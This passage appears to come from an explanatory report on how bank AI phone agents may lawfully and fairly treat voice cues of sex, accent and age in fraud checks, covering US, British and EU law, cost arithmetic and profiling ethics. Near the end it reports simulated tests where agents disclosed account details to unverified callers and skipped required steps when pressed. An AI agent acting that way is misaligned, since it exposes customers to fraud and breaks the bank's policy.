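The CFPB's official commentary treats direct discrimination as illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". On that reading, a bank can't defend itself by showing that nobody told the model to judge callers by sex. But new commentary in the 2026 rule covers neutral criteria only if they are proxies designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. A bank could argue that its model reacted to pitch, that pitch is a neutral criterion, and that nobody intended to advantage or disadvantage callers by sex.

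This defence is weak if the model compared the caller's pitch with the title "Mrs". The same voice would have passed on Mr Nowak's account, so the outcome depended on sex. The defence is stronger if the model flags hoarse callers regardless of the customer's record. No court appears to have ruled on either case. A bank that discovers this pattern in its own tests and does nothing will find it harder to argue that the result was unintended.

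### The duty to give the true reason

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, its written notice must either give specific reasons or explain how she can get them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failing score. It doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, but it must name each principal factor, even if she won't see why it's relevant.

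If an agent refuses to raise Mrs Nowak's credit limit because of her voice, an honest notice would have to mention her voice and probably her recorded sex, which would come close to admitting discrimination. A notice saying "We could not verify your identity" would be misleading if she had answered every question correctly. If the log didn't show that the model had reacted to her voice, the bank couldn't write an accurate notice.

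The duty to give a written reason applies only when a failed call leads to what Regulation B calls adverse action, which includes refusing an application, refusing a higher limit, closing an account and making its terms worse. The CFPB excludes some refusals, such as declining a purchase at the till when the circumstances suggest fraud. Refusing to discuss a balance probably isn't adverse action either, and lawyers could argue both ways about a temporary block. The ban on discrimination applies in all these cases, even where the customer has no right to a written reason.

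### The 2026 rule on indirect discrimination

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test". Under this test, a lender could break the law through a neutral practice that harmed a protected group more than others, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the test, and Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for it. A summary by the law firm Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), calls the rule the most significant change to Regulation B since it began.

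The CFPB mainly relies on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" traits such as sex and race. The housing and employment laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed claims of indirect discrimination also contain phrases about effects. For example, the Fair Housing Act forbids sellers and landlords to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Court treated that phrase as central in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). The Act that covers credit has no such phrase. The CFPB says that the Federal Reserve, which wrote the original Regulation B, relied only on congressional reports when it adopted the effects test in the 1970s.

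The CFPB also argues that the test defeats the Act's purpose, because a lender worried about unequal results may start adjusting its policies by race or sex. The Act is meant to prevent such adjustments, which may also raise constitutional problems.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The critics' best textual argument is that *Inclusive Communities* allowed claims of indirect discrimination under another section of the Fair Housing Act, the one on property loans, even though that section also contains no phrase about effects. The CFPB replies that the Court had other clues there, including a nearby exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only direct discrimination. The agency finds no comparable clue in the credit law.

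Critics of the CFPB's position think the Act's text supports an effects test. When a court sets punitive damages, it must consider how far the lender's violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that Congress may have meant degrees of intent, such as recklessness. That reading is a little strained, but the critics' argument doesn't settle the question either. The CFPB's own commentary accepts that direct discrimination can happen without conscious intent, so the damages provision would make sense even without an effects test.

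The congressional reports support the critics. According to a 1976 Senate report, which cited the Supreme Court's leading employment case on such effects, courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices. Critics add that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. How much this history counts depends on whether a judge is willing to use it when the Act's text has no phrase about effects.

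The practical dispute matters more for AI agents. The NCRC, a coalition of community-lending groups, argued that the test counters unconscious prejudice. Others said it was especially important for automated credit models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB replied that lenders remain liable if they use a neutral rule as a deliberate proxy, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice. That gap exists for voice checks, because a speaker-verification system that wrongly rejects far more genuine customers with one accent may involve no proxy and no intent.

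Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The first began in Washington, D.C., on 27 May with the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in that state on 29 October.

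The rule therefore remains in force. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. That seems reasonable given the Court's emphasis on the text of statutes, but the question is open. The CFPB acknowledges that two appeals courts have found that the Act allows claims of indirect discrimination, though the Supreme Court later set aside one of those decisions for other reasons. The other came from the appeals court that covers California and much of the West, and customers there can still cite it.

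The Act shields anyone who follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. This might protect a bank that relied on the CFPB's 2026 rule when it set a neutral voice threshold, but it wouldn't protect a bank that told its agent to check sex or national origin, because the rule never allowed that. Error rates by group could still be evidence of direct discrimination. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistics alone cannot prove such discrimination, but the CFPB left the question to the courts.

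### US accounts that aren't credit

No general federal statute forbids a private bank to discriminate by sex or age against customers with current or savings accounts. In 2022 the CFPB tried to narrow this gap by telling its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, but a federal court in Texas threw out the change in 2023.

Section 1981, part of a civil-rights law from 1866, gives people of every race the same right to make and enforce contracts and enjoy their benefits. It applies to deposit accounts as well as loans. The Supreme Court has held that it covers ancestry and ethnic characteristics, so it could protect a customer whom a bank distrusts because of their Armenian or Polish descent. It doesn't cover sex, age, or national origin in the narrow sense of the country someone comes from.

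Section 1981 is also hard to use. A customer must show that the discrimination was intentional and, since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), that she would have been treated better if not for her race. If an agent refuses a caller because of a wrong postcode, an unfamiliar number and a reaction to her surname, she would have to show that it would have accepted her without that reaction.

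The Americans with Disabilities Act covers banks and limits rules that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the rules are necessary. A bank that refuses service because a caller's speech is slurred or synthetic could violate the Act without meaning to. Federal regulations also require businesses to answer calls from relay services as they answer other calls. On many relay calls, an operator reads out what a deaf or speech-impaired customer types, so the bank hears the operator's voice. An agent that refuses callers for a voice mismatch would turn many of these customers away.

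State laws fill much of the remaining gap, but they differ. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bars all business establishments from discriminating by sex, gender identity, ancestry, national origin or primary language, among other characteristics. A customer can claim at least $4,000 for each violation. California courts generally require proof of intentional discrimination unless the firm has also broken the federal disability law, so the Act applies more readily to a written rule about how customers should sound than to a threshold that produces biased results.

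Other states also accept claims based on effects, so a bank with customers across the country can't treat the CFPB's rule as the only standard. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on indirect discrimination in December 2025 that cover lending and services open to the public, including automated decisions. In July 2025, the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general alleged, among other things, that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

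### When an accent stands for national origin

US credit law prohibits discrimination based on national origin but doesn't mention accent. Employment law is the best guide to when accent counts as a proxy for national origin. The federal employment regulator defines national-origin discrimination to include treating people unfairly because they have the "linguistic characteristics" of a national-origin group. In *Fragante v. Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court accepted that accent and national origin are often hard to separate. It still ruled against Manuel Fragante, a Filipino applicant for a public-facing clerk's job, because the city had honestly judged that the public would have trouble understanding his speech.

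The case suggests a workable distinction between failing to understand a caller and reacting to her presumed origin. An agent might ask Mrs Nowak to spell her name simply because it can't make out what she said. It is reacting to her presumed origin if it demands more proof because it expects a woman called Nowak to sound Polish and she doesn't, or because it distrusts callers who sound Polish. A bank that distrusted callers with a regional accent, such as a Texan one, would be behaving foolishly, but it would not usually be discriminating by national origin.

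In Britain, the Equality Act defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. In *Carozzi v University of Hertfordshire* (2024), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that comments about an accent can relate to race, because an accent may be an important part of someone's national or ethnic identity. That was a harassment case, but the same reasoning could apply to a bank that treats an accent as suspicious.

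### Britain's Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, covers anyone who provides a service to the public, so it applies whether the agent works for a bank or a utility. A provider must not discriminate by refusing service, offering worse terms, ending the service or causing the customer any other detriment.

A motive such as preventing fraud doesn't excuse direct sex discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct discrimination because Mr James, aged 61, would have swum free if he had been a woman. Similarly, a man with Mrs Nowak's deep voice would have passed a check against his own record, so she fails because she is a woman.

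A bank would probably cite *Smith v Safeway* (1996), in which a supermarket dismissed a male assistant for his ponytail. The Court of Appeal held that employers may set different standards of appearance for men and women if the standards, taken as a whole, are equally conventional. The bank could argue that it expects men and women to sound different and stops customers of either sex who don't fit that expectation. But a customer can't choose her natural voice in the way that staff can choose to follow a dress code. A court would probably find *James* a closer precedent, though none seems to have decided the point.

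Gender reassignment is a separate protected characteristic. It covers anyone who proposes to undergo, is undergoing or has undergone a process of reassigning their sex, which need not be medical. In *For Women Scotland* (2025), the Supreme Court held that "sex" in the Act means biological sex, but confirmed that trans people keep their protection under gender reassignment. They can also claim sex discrimination if someone treats them worse because of the sex they appear to be.

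In court, Lloyds's defence that it didn't know Miss A was transgender would have mattered to a claim of direct discrimination, because gender reassignment must be a reason for the treatment. An employee who thinks he is talking to a male thief may not be thinking about gender reassignment. A claim of indirect discrimination doesn't depend on what the bank knew. The customer would need to show that comparing voices with records puts trans people at a particular disadvantage, and that it put her at that disadvantage. Since 2024, a woman who isn't trans but suffers the same disadvantage, such as the deep-voiced Mrs Nowak, has also been able to bring such a claim.

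The bank can then try to justify the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Stopping fraud is plainly a legitimate aim, but proportionality is harder to show without evidence that the voice check catches impostors whom a less harmful check would miss. A neutral speaker-verification threshold is easier to defend if the bank has measured its error rates, tried to reduce the gaps between groups and given rejected customers another way to pass. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants need not explain why a rule disadvantages their group. A customer could therefore rely on the system's results without knowing how the model works.

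A bank has more freedom over age. The Act exempts financial services from the ban on age discrimination, but a firm that considers age when assessing risk must use relevant information from a source it can reasonably rely on. This might allow a British bank to make an extra check when a caller sounds 25 and the customer is 88. The bank would need good data on fraud against very old customers, and a hunch about a healthy-sounding 68-year-old would not be enough.

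Firms must also plan and make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers in advance, so a bank can't wait until a customer who speaks through a device fails its synthetic-voice check before considering adjustments.

### How an ombudsman's test differs

A British customer can sue in a county court (a sheriff court in Scotland) or complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The court decides whether the firm broke the Equality Act. If the facts would support a finding of discrimination and the firm can't show another explanation, the court must rule for the customer. Showing another explanation is harder for a bank whose agent keeps no record of why it became suspicious.

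An ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, taking account of the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice. The ombudsman does not have to find that the firm broke the Act or, as in Miss A's case, that anyone meant to discriminate. If the customer accepts the final decision, it binds the firm. The process costs her nothing, so it is often the more realistic choice for a modest loss.

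The same flexibility can favour a firm. An ombudsman may accept a delay as a sensible response to several real warning signs even if the caller was genuine, as happened when Miss A's payment raised two flags. A court may still find a voice rule unlawful after an ombudsman has rejected a complaint about it, and even a lawful rule may be unfair to a customer stranded abroad.

British payment rules require a bank that blocks a card to tell the customer why, before the block or immediately afterwards, unless doing so would compromise security or break the law. "For security reasons" would be a poor explanation if the only concern was that a female customer sounded like a man.

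### European equality and data-protection law

EU directives on race and sex equality cover services available to the public, including banking. The closest case is *CHEZ* (2015), which the EU's Court of Justice decided. A Bulgarian electricity supplier had put meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, while customers elsewhere had theirs at eye level. The supplier said this was to stop tampering. The court held that the policy could be direct discrimination if the supplier had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin. Even if the policy was neutral, it had to be necessary and proportionate. The shopkeeper who complained wasn't Roma, but she could still sue because the policy affected her too. A customer whom a bank mistook for an Armenian might make a similar argument in an EU court.

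The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also forbids firms to process biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception applies. This ban covers voiceprints that banks use for speaker verification. The usual exception is the customer's explicit consent, which she must be free to refuse, so the bank needs another way to identify her.

The ban on biometric identification may not cover software that only guesses whether a caller is male or female, because the guess doesn't identify anyone uniquely. But the guess is still personal data, and the bank must show that it is necessary, fair and accurate enough for its purpose. Preventing fraud counts as a legitimate interest under the GDPR, but that doesn't make this check necessary. Inferring ethnic origin from an accent is riskier, because data that reveals ethnic origin has the same special protection as biometric identification.

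The bank must also justify having recorded the title "Mrs". In *Mousse* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that a French railway company did not need a customer's title to sell a ticket and could have addressed customers politely without one. A bank may have better reasons to record a customer's sex, but it can't assume that it may use a title collected for letters in fraud checks.

The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Blocking someone's only account probably has such an effect, but a thirty-second extra check probably doesn't. The bank may automate such a decision only on certain grounds, such as necessity for a contract, explicit consent or authorisation by law. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let the customer contest the decision and have a person review it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing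 a score can itself be an automated decision if another firm relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee simply follow a vendor's fraud score.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions in Britain's version of the GDPR. Firms must still offer safeguards such as human review, and stricter limits remain for sensitive data.

### The EU's AI Act

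The AI Act separates biometric verification, which includes speaker verification, from two other functions that a fraud vendor may sell with it. The Act doesn't class a system as high-risk if its only purpose is to confirm that a caller is who she claims to be, though the GDPR still applies.

Biometric categorisation systems use biometric data to assign people to groups. Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned those that infer certain characteristics, including race, religion and sexual orientation, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Sex and age aren't on that list. Systems that categorise people by other "sensitive or protected" characteristics are high-risk, which brings duties on testing, records and human oversight. Software that estimates callers' sex might count as high-risk, since EU equality law protects sex. But an explanatory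 passage in the Act refers only to characteristics with special protection under the GDPR, which don't include sex, so the classification is uncertain until regulators or courts settle it.

The EU AI Act classes credit-scoring systems as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. That exemption is in the entry on credit scoring, not the one on biometrics, so a vendor can't assume that calling its sex-estimation software a fraud tool takes it out of the biometric category.

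The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on these high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a bank should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date. The bans already apply, and the duty to make sure callers know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, has applied since August 2026.

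### Consent for voiceprints

Some US states also restrict voiceprints. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a firm to give written notice and get a written release before it collects one. Customers can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The law exempts most banks because they follow federal financial-privacy rules, but it doesn't exempt utilities, and a bank's exemption may not cover its vendors.

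A California law from the 1970s forbids using voiceprints without the speaker's express written consent to judge whether a statement is true. Customers have sued financial firms under it, arguing that a system judges the truth of a statement when it checks the claim "I am Teresa Nowak." Consent to a voiceprint doesn't make a discriminatory use of it lawful.

### Four designs

The table covers cases where the firm is a bank and the customer is an adult. Where courts haven't ruled on a design, it gives the more likely answer.

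| Design | US credit account | US deposit account | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A written rule: ask for more proof if the voice doesn't fit the recorded sex | Direct discrimination, with no exception for fraud prevention | No general federal ban, but laws such as California's may forbid it | Probably direct sex discrimination, which the bank can't justify; may also be indirect discrimination against trans customers | Sex-equality law probably forbids it; the bank must also justify using the data, and the software may be high-risk |
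| The model infers a mismatch unprompted | High risk of liability if it compares voice with recorded sex; the bank may dispute intent and struggle to give true reasons | Depends on the state; section 1981 applies only to intentional discrimination by race or ancestry | The bank is liable even without a bad motive, and a missing explanation counts against it | Equality and data rules still apply; the AI Act's biometric category may not, if the system wasn't meant to sort callers |
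| A neutral speaker-verification threshold | Under the 2026 rule, no liability for unequal effects alone; courts may disagree | Some states allow claims based on effects; disability law applies | Lawful if proportionate, which requires error rates by group and another way to pass | Usually needs explicit consent and an alternative; not high-risk if it only confirms identity |
| An extra check for everyone | Lowest risk, if the agent applies it equally | Lowest risk, but disabled customers may need another route | Lawful if proportionate, with reasonable adjustments | Lawful if the bank collects only what it needs and the check doesn't unfairly exclude a group |

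## Deciding what the agent may do when a voice seems wrong

A caller with a deep voice answers Mrs Nowak's security questions and asks for a new card at a new address. The bank could have told its agent to do any of four things:

- ignore the mismatch
- ask for an extra check because of the mismatch
- hold or refuse the request because of the mismatch
- require the same strong check of everyone who makes a risky request, however they sound.

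The law rules out some of these policies for some accounts. Where it allows more than one, the bank has to decide whether acting on the mismatch is worth the harm.

### The case for a short delay

The best argument for using the cue is that a mismatch makes it more likely that the caller is an impostor, and a stolen account does far more harm than a short delay, so the agent should delay callers whose voices don't fit. The bank can accept this argument without thinking that women with deep voices are dishonest.

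The claim about probability is true on average. In the million-call example, a mismatch raises the chance of fraud from 0.1% to 1.8%. But the claim is false for a customer whose voice the software misreads half the time.

The claim about cost is true if you compare one theft with one delay. But the bank can't delay only the impostor. It also delays about 54 genuine customers for each impostor it flags, so it should act only if

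p × loss prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

where p is the chance that a flagged caller is an impostor. At 1.8%, the loss prevented must be about 54 times the cost of a false alarm.

If an extra check costs £5, counting staff time and the customer's patience, it has to prevent an average loss of about £270. A thief with a new card could easily spend more than that, so the check can pay for itself. A block can cost far more. Lloyds had to pay Miss A £1,226, and a block that expensive would have to prevent an average loss of about £66,000, far more than the $11,284 she was trying to send. Her award also covered the bank's other mistakes, but even a block costing a quarter as much would have to prevent an average loss of more than £16,000.

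An extra check prevents a loss smaller than the sum at risk, because some impostors pass it. If 22% of them get past a one-time code, as Pindrop found, the average sum at risk must be about £346 to justify the check. If the check is another knowledge question, which impostors pass 53% of the time, the sum must be about £574. If a code has already stopped 95% of impostors before the agent considers the voice, a £5 check must prevent a loss of about £5,400 to be worthwhile.

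A false alarm also costs more than £5 on average if some genuine customers fail the check. If 5% fail, and one in twenty of those ends up as badly off as Miss A, the average cost rises to about £8 and the loss prevented must be at least £435. If every failure ended that badly, the figures would be £66 and about £3,600.

The argument therefore supports an easy, effective check when a request could cost the customer a lot of money. It doesn't support a check before the agent reads out a balance, and it rarely supports a refusal.

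### Checking everyone instead

Even a check that does more good than harm may be worse than another policy. Suppose 99,900 of the genuine calls and 800 of the impostors' calls involve a risky request, such as sending a card to a new address. An extra check stops 78% of the impostors and 5% of the genuine customers who face it. The table applies each policy to the risky requests only.

| Policy | Impostors stopped | Genuine customers given an extra check | Genuine customers refused |
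|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the mismatch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra check after a mismatch | 312 | 2,697 | 135 |
| Refuse after a mismatch | 400 | 0 | 2,697 |
| Same check for everyone | 624 | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Refusing callers after a mismatch stops 88 more impostors than an extra check does, but it also turns away 2,562 more genuine customers, which is hard to defend for any ordinary request.

The choice between checking some callers and checking all of them is closer. Checking everyone stops twice as many impostors, but each additional impostor stopped requires about 312 more checks, which cost £1,560 at £5 each, and results in about 16 more refusals of genuine customers. If each refusal costs £50, checking everyone breaks even when the average loss prevented is about £2,300. A bank could reasonably check everyone who wants to move £10,000 and nobody who wants to move £50.

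For requests in between, the voice cue is more efficient on these figures. But an impostor can disguise his voice to avoid a check that depends on a mismatch, which wouldn't work if everyone were checked.

### Who pays, and whether they can ever pass

The cost rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. A customer whose voice the software misreads half the time faces an extra check on half of her risky requests, while other customers face one on fewer than 3%. The bank keeps most of the money it saves by catching impostors, and her lost time doesn't appear in its accounts. The CFPB counted extra scrutiny as a harm when Citibank applied it because of applicants' surnames, which weakens any argument that an extra check is harmless.

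Checking everyone saves her no time, since she now faces the check on every risky request, and her chance of a refusal rises from 2.5% to 5%. One fair objection is that this treats people equally by making nearly everybody worse off. But she no longer has to wonder why the agent singled her out. The check is also more likely to improve, because a bank that wrongly refuses 4,995 customers will get complaints, whereas it could overlook 135 refusals for years.

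The rule also applies whether or not a customer can do anything about the suspicion. If Mrs Nowak fails a code because her phone is upstairs, she can fetch it. If she calls from a new number, the bank can add it to her record once she has proved who she is, but she has no similar way to resolve a suspicion based on her deep voice.

### May a group average count against one person?

Philosophers have debated this question in a harsher setting, where the group is racial and the check is a police stop. In *Racial Profiling* (2004), one of the most cited defences, Risse and Zeckhauser argue that police may sometimes use race in deciding whom to stop. They assume that membership of the group correlates with the crime, and that using it prevents more crime than other measures would for the same money and disruption. If either assumption fails, they see no case for profiling.

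They then argue that critics overstate the harm. Much of the resentment people feel when police stop them comes from racism elsewhere in society, and would remain if profiling ended. Only the harm that profiling adds should count against it, and they think that harm is modest, though they admit they can't prove it. As for fairness, they argue that societies often spread the burdens of a public good unequally, as when people who live beside a new runway put up with the noise so that everyone can fly. On this view, a group that bears more of the burden has no complaint if it still gains overall or receives compensation.

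Customers whose voices the software often misreads would struggle to see how they benefit, because the cue does little to protect their accounts. Compensation is more practical for a bank than for a police force, because the bank can credit the customer's account. Risse and Zeckhauser worry that such payments might seem insulting, and a customer would probably be insulted to receive £5 because the software failed to recognise her voice as a woman's.

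Lever (2007) rejects their way of counting harm, arguing that existing injustice makes an added harm more serious. She borrows an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A hospital short of sterile gloves should take special care with patients whose immune systems are weak, since a minor infection could kill them. It can't dismiss the infection as a small addition to their existing illness. Lever also disputes Risse's claim that white people wouldn't mind if police profiled them. She replies that they may not mind being classed as white but would probably mind being classed as prone to crime.

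Lever quotes Risse's answer that other people would have a complaint if society didn't try hard to reduce crime. This is a serious point for banks too, because losing her savings harms a customer much more than having to read out a code. It is a reason to have an effective check, but it doesn't show that the check should depend on voice.

Another objection is that profiling demeans people. Mogensen explains in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice* that Deborah Hellman thinks profiling Black Americans is wrong because it echoes an old slur about Black people and crime. Hosein (2018) also argues that which groups the police may profile depends on the social context. This fits the voice cases. An agent that tells a trans woman she doesn't sound like the customer repeats something she has probably heard before, while a 70-year-old who is told they sound 55 may be pleased.

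Mogensen points out that objections of this kind seem to work only if people know about the profiling. An AI agent could ask for a code because of how a caller sounds and never say why. He proposes a principle to explain why even secret profiling is wrong. Other things being equal, it is wrong to treat someone worse because of a judgement about her conduct based on a trait she isn't responsible for, if she also isn't responsible for people using the trait this way. He considers this wrong fairly minor by itself, but serious when it is part of a larger pattern that keeps a group down.

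Under this principle, Citibank's rule about surnames is plainly wrong. How the principle applies to voices is less clear, because Mogensen allows police to use race when they are looking for a mugger whom a witness has described. If the man they stop is the mugger, he is responsible for the description. A bank could say the same of an impostor, who made his own voice suspicious by claiming to be Mrs Nowak. The bank is checking whether the caller is one particular woman, so it doesn't need to assume that either sex commits more fraud.

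This is probably the best philosophical defence of the cue, but the comparison is imperfect. A witness describes someone she saw, whereas Mrs Nowak's record contains no description of her voice, so the agent has to make one up from how other women sound. The defence is even weaker once she has passed several strong checks in the same deep voice, because the bank then knows that its description is wrong.

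Nearly all evidence relies on generalisation, so the bank could hardly avoid it by judging her as an individual, as some people would want. Liu and Liang (2020) quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who says that what looks like individual analysis is "simply an aggregate of stereotypes". An unfamiliar phone number counts against a caller only because impostors use such numbers more often. *Differences That Make a Difference* suggests that a more useful test of profiling by computer is whether it places unreasonable burdens on people. A deep voice may lead to an extra check every month for life, while a new phone number leads to only one.

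Risse and Zeckhauser also consider searching everyone, and mostly reject it because they think the extra money would do more good if spent on the causes of racial inequality. But they accept that airports are different, because relatively few people pass through them, and passengers know about the search in advance and can see others being searched. A risky request to a bank is much more like boarding a plane than driving down a motorway. Their defence is also meant for officers who must decide quickly or deal with large numbers of people, whereas an agent on the phone can ask for more proof. So even on their terms, a bank should normally ignore mismatches of sex or accent and check everyone who makes a risky request.

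### What the US government requires of its own systems

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets requirements for the US government's own online services on behalf of NIST, the federal standards agency. It allows some use of faces and fingerprints but bans recognising people by voice.

The standard covers people who log in to government systems over a network. A bank may adopt it voluntarily but doesn't have to, and NIST didn't write it with phone calls in mind. The ban also concerns recognising a particular person, not guessing a caller's sex. Still, it would be odd for a bank to consider Mrs Nowak's own recording too weak as evidence and rely on the average woman's voice instead.

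Temoshok and colleagues are cautious about biometrics in general because published error rates don't account for deliberate impersonation, and a face or fingerprint isn't a secret. They require a biometric check to be used with a physical device, such as a phone, and say people must always have a non-biometric alternative.

NIST also requires the system to wrongly accept no more than one in 10,000 impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone. It must meet that limit in every demographic group, including by sex and skin tone where these affect its accuracy. The best speaker-verification system in Thebaud and colleagues' test had an equal error rate of about 1%, so at that setting it wrongly accepted about a hundred times as many impostors as NIST allows. A bank could get closer to the limit with a stricter threshold, but it would reject more genuine customers.

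Everyone must face the same fixed threshold because Temoshok and colleagues consider changing it for each group "not feasible". This avoids having to decide which group a caller belongs to, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The standard limits false acceptances for each group, but for false rejections it only recommends an overall rate below 5%. A system could therefore protect every group's accounts equally well and still reject far more genuine customers in one group, which makes the non-biometric alternative especially important.

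A bank that keeps speaker verification should copy that alternative. It could also copy the rules on complaints, which require the provider to make the complaints process easy to find and use, and to assess whether it solves people's problems.

### Codes, devices, call-backs and branches

A strong check for everyone is only as fair as the check. Each of the usual ones shuts out some genuine customers.

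| Check | How an impostor may pass | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Buys the answers or belongs to the family | People with poor memories, or with accounts opened decades ago |
| Code sent to a phone | Tricks the customer into reading it out, or picks up her phone | People with no signal, a new number or no mobile |
| Approval on a registered device | Steals the device and its PIN, or talks the customer into approving | People without a smartphone, or who have just lost one |
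| Call-back to the number on file | Redirects the number, or answers the customer's home phone | People who have moved, are abroad or can't hear well on the phone |
| Branch visit with photo ID | Brings a forged document | People who are housebound, abroad, far from a branch or waiting for new ID |

Temoshok and colleagues don't count codes that people enter by hand as resistant to phishing, because a thief can trick a customer into revealing one. A device that authenticates cryptographically can be resistant, because the customer has no code to pass on. They also say that public services shouldn't stop several people from registering the same device, since families often share a phone. That lets a couple with one mobile both register it, but it also makes it easier for a grandson to get his grandmother's code.

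Some companies now require stronger identity checks for certain types of request. Jadhav (2026), in *Regula, Bernini add step-up identity checks to AI customer workflows*, reports on one product that adds document and face checks for higher-risk actions. This doesn't require judging the caller's voice, but the customer needs a valid document and, presumably, a camera.

The New Zealand woman who couldn't say when her account was opened faced a uniform check with no alternative. She also said she found the employee's accent hard to understand. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme rejected her complaint and noted that the other questions weren't difficult, but it reminded the bank of its promise, under the industry's code of practice, to do its best for older and disabled customers.

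Letting callers who fail one check try another helps genuine customers but weakens security. Suppose each check wrongly fails 5% of genuine customers and lets through 22% of impostors. If the results are independent, the second check reduces refusals of genuine customers from 4,995 to about 250, but it also reduces the number of impostors stopped from 624 to about 487. The bank might accept that for a new card but not for a £50,000 transfer.

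The two routes must not both fail for the same reason. Miss A, who was in Jordan, could use neither a code sent to her phone nor a branch visit, but approval through an app might have worked over wifi.

The agent also has to follow the bank's policy, and agents do this unevenly. In simulated bank calls run by Meyer and colleagues, agents nearly always resisted callers who claimed to be bank staff. They were much worse at withholding details from callers who had failed verification, and they often skipped a required step when a caller pressed them. An instruction such as "a mismatch justifies one more question but never a refusal" requires the kind of restraint they showed least reliably. "Ask for a code from everyone who wants a card sent to a new address" is easier to follow, and a supervisor can check the log to see whether the agent did it.

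### An 88-year-old who sounds 25

Suppose Mrs Nowak is 88, and a caller who sounds about 25 gives her name, passes the code and asks to move her savings to a new account. On the favourable guesses used earlier, about 6.5% of such flags would be correct, or one for every 14 false alarms. A £5 check would pay for itself if each correct flag prevented a loss of about £71. Even a refusal that cost as much as Miss A's could pay for itself if the loss prevented was £17,500, and Mrs Nowak's savings may well exceed that.

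Instead of refusing the transfer or paying it immediately, the bank can hold it for a day and contact the customer by a route that the caller is unlikely to control. Another code won't help if her grandson has her phone, and neither will a call to the house they share. A letter might help, or a call to someone she has already named as a trusted contact. The bank could do this for every large transfer to a new account, regardless of how old the caller sounds.

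If that would delay too many people, the best candidate for an exception is a very wide gap between the customer's age and how old the caller sounds. The bank would need its own data showing that the gap predicts fraud, and a legal basis for using it. It should use the exception only to place holds on large transfers. A customer who sounds young for her age should be able to have the flag switched off once she has proved her identity.

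The agent should also ask every caller at the start whether they are the account holder or calling for someone else, so that an honest helper has no reason to pose as the customer.

### The right voice and the wrong code

Now suppose the caller sounds exactly as the agent expects Mrs Nowak to sound, but fails the code. In the example, about 11% of callers who fail a code on a risky request are impostors. If the voice fits the recorded sex, the figure falls to about 6%, which is still far too high for the agent to post a card to a new address. A voice that fits also doesn't help the agent detect an impostor who is using a clone of Mrs Nowak's voice.

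It also means about 94% of these callers are genuine, so the agent shouldn't treat her as a thief either. It should offer her another way to prove who she is, without locking the account or leaving a note that accuses her of fraud. If she has lost her card, the bank could let the agent freeze it before she has proved who she is, since a thief gains little from freezing a card.

Most people who fail a code check are genuine, as are most people whose voices don't fit, so the low odds of fraud count against both checks. Codes are easier to defend because a customer who fails can try again, use another route or update her number. The agent withholds the card because she hasn't yet proved her identity.

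### A voice that has changed since enrolment

A customer recorded his voice for speaker verification five years ago. He has since taken testosterone, and his voice no longer matches the recording. A failed match is better evidence of an impostor than a voice that doesn't fit demographic expectations, but this customer is not an impostor, and the match will fail every time he calls.

The agent should treat a failed voice match as missing proof of identity and move to a non-biometric check. It doesn't need to ask why the customer's voice has changed. Someone who has had a stroke or throat surgery should get the same check without having to explain their medical history.

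Once he passes, the bank can offer to replace the recording. NIST's standard lets systems update a stored sample from later successful logins to keep up with changes in the person, which would suit a voice that changes gradually with age. A sudden change needs a fresh recording, but an impostor who got this far could register his own voice and pass as the customer from then on. The bank should require its strongest check before accepting a new recording, and notify the customer through contact details that were on file before the call.

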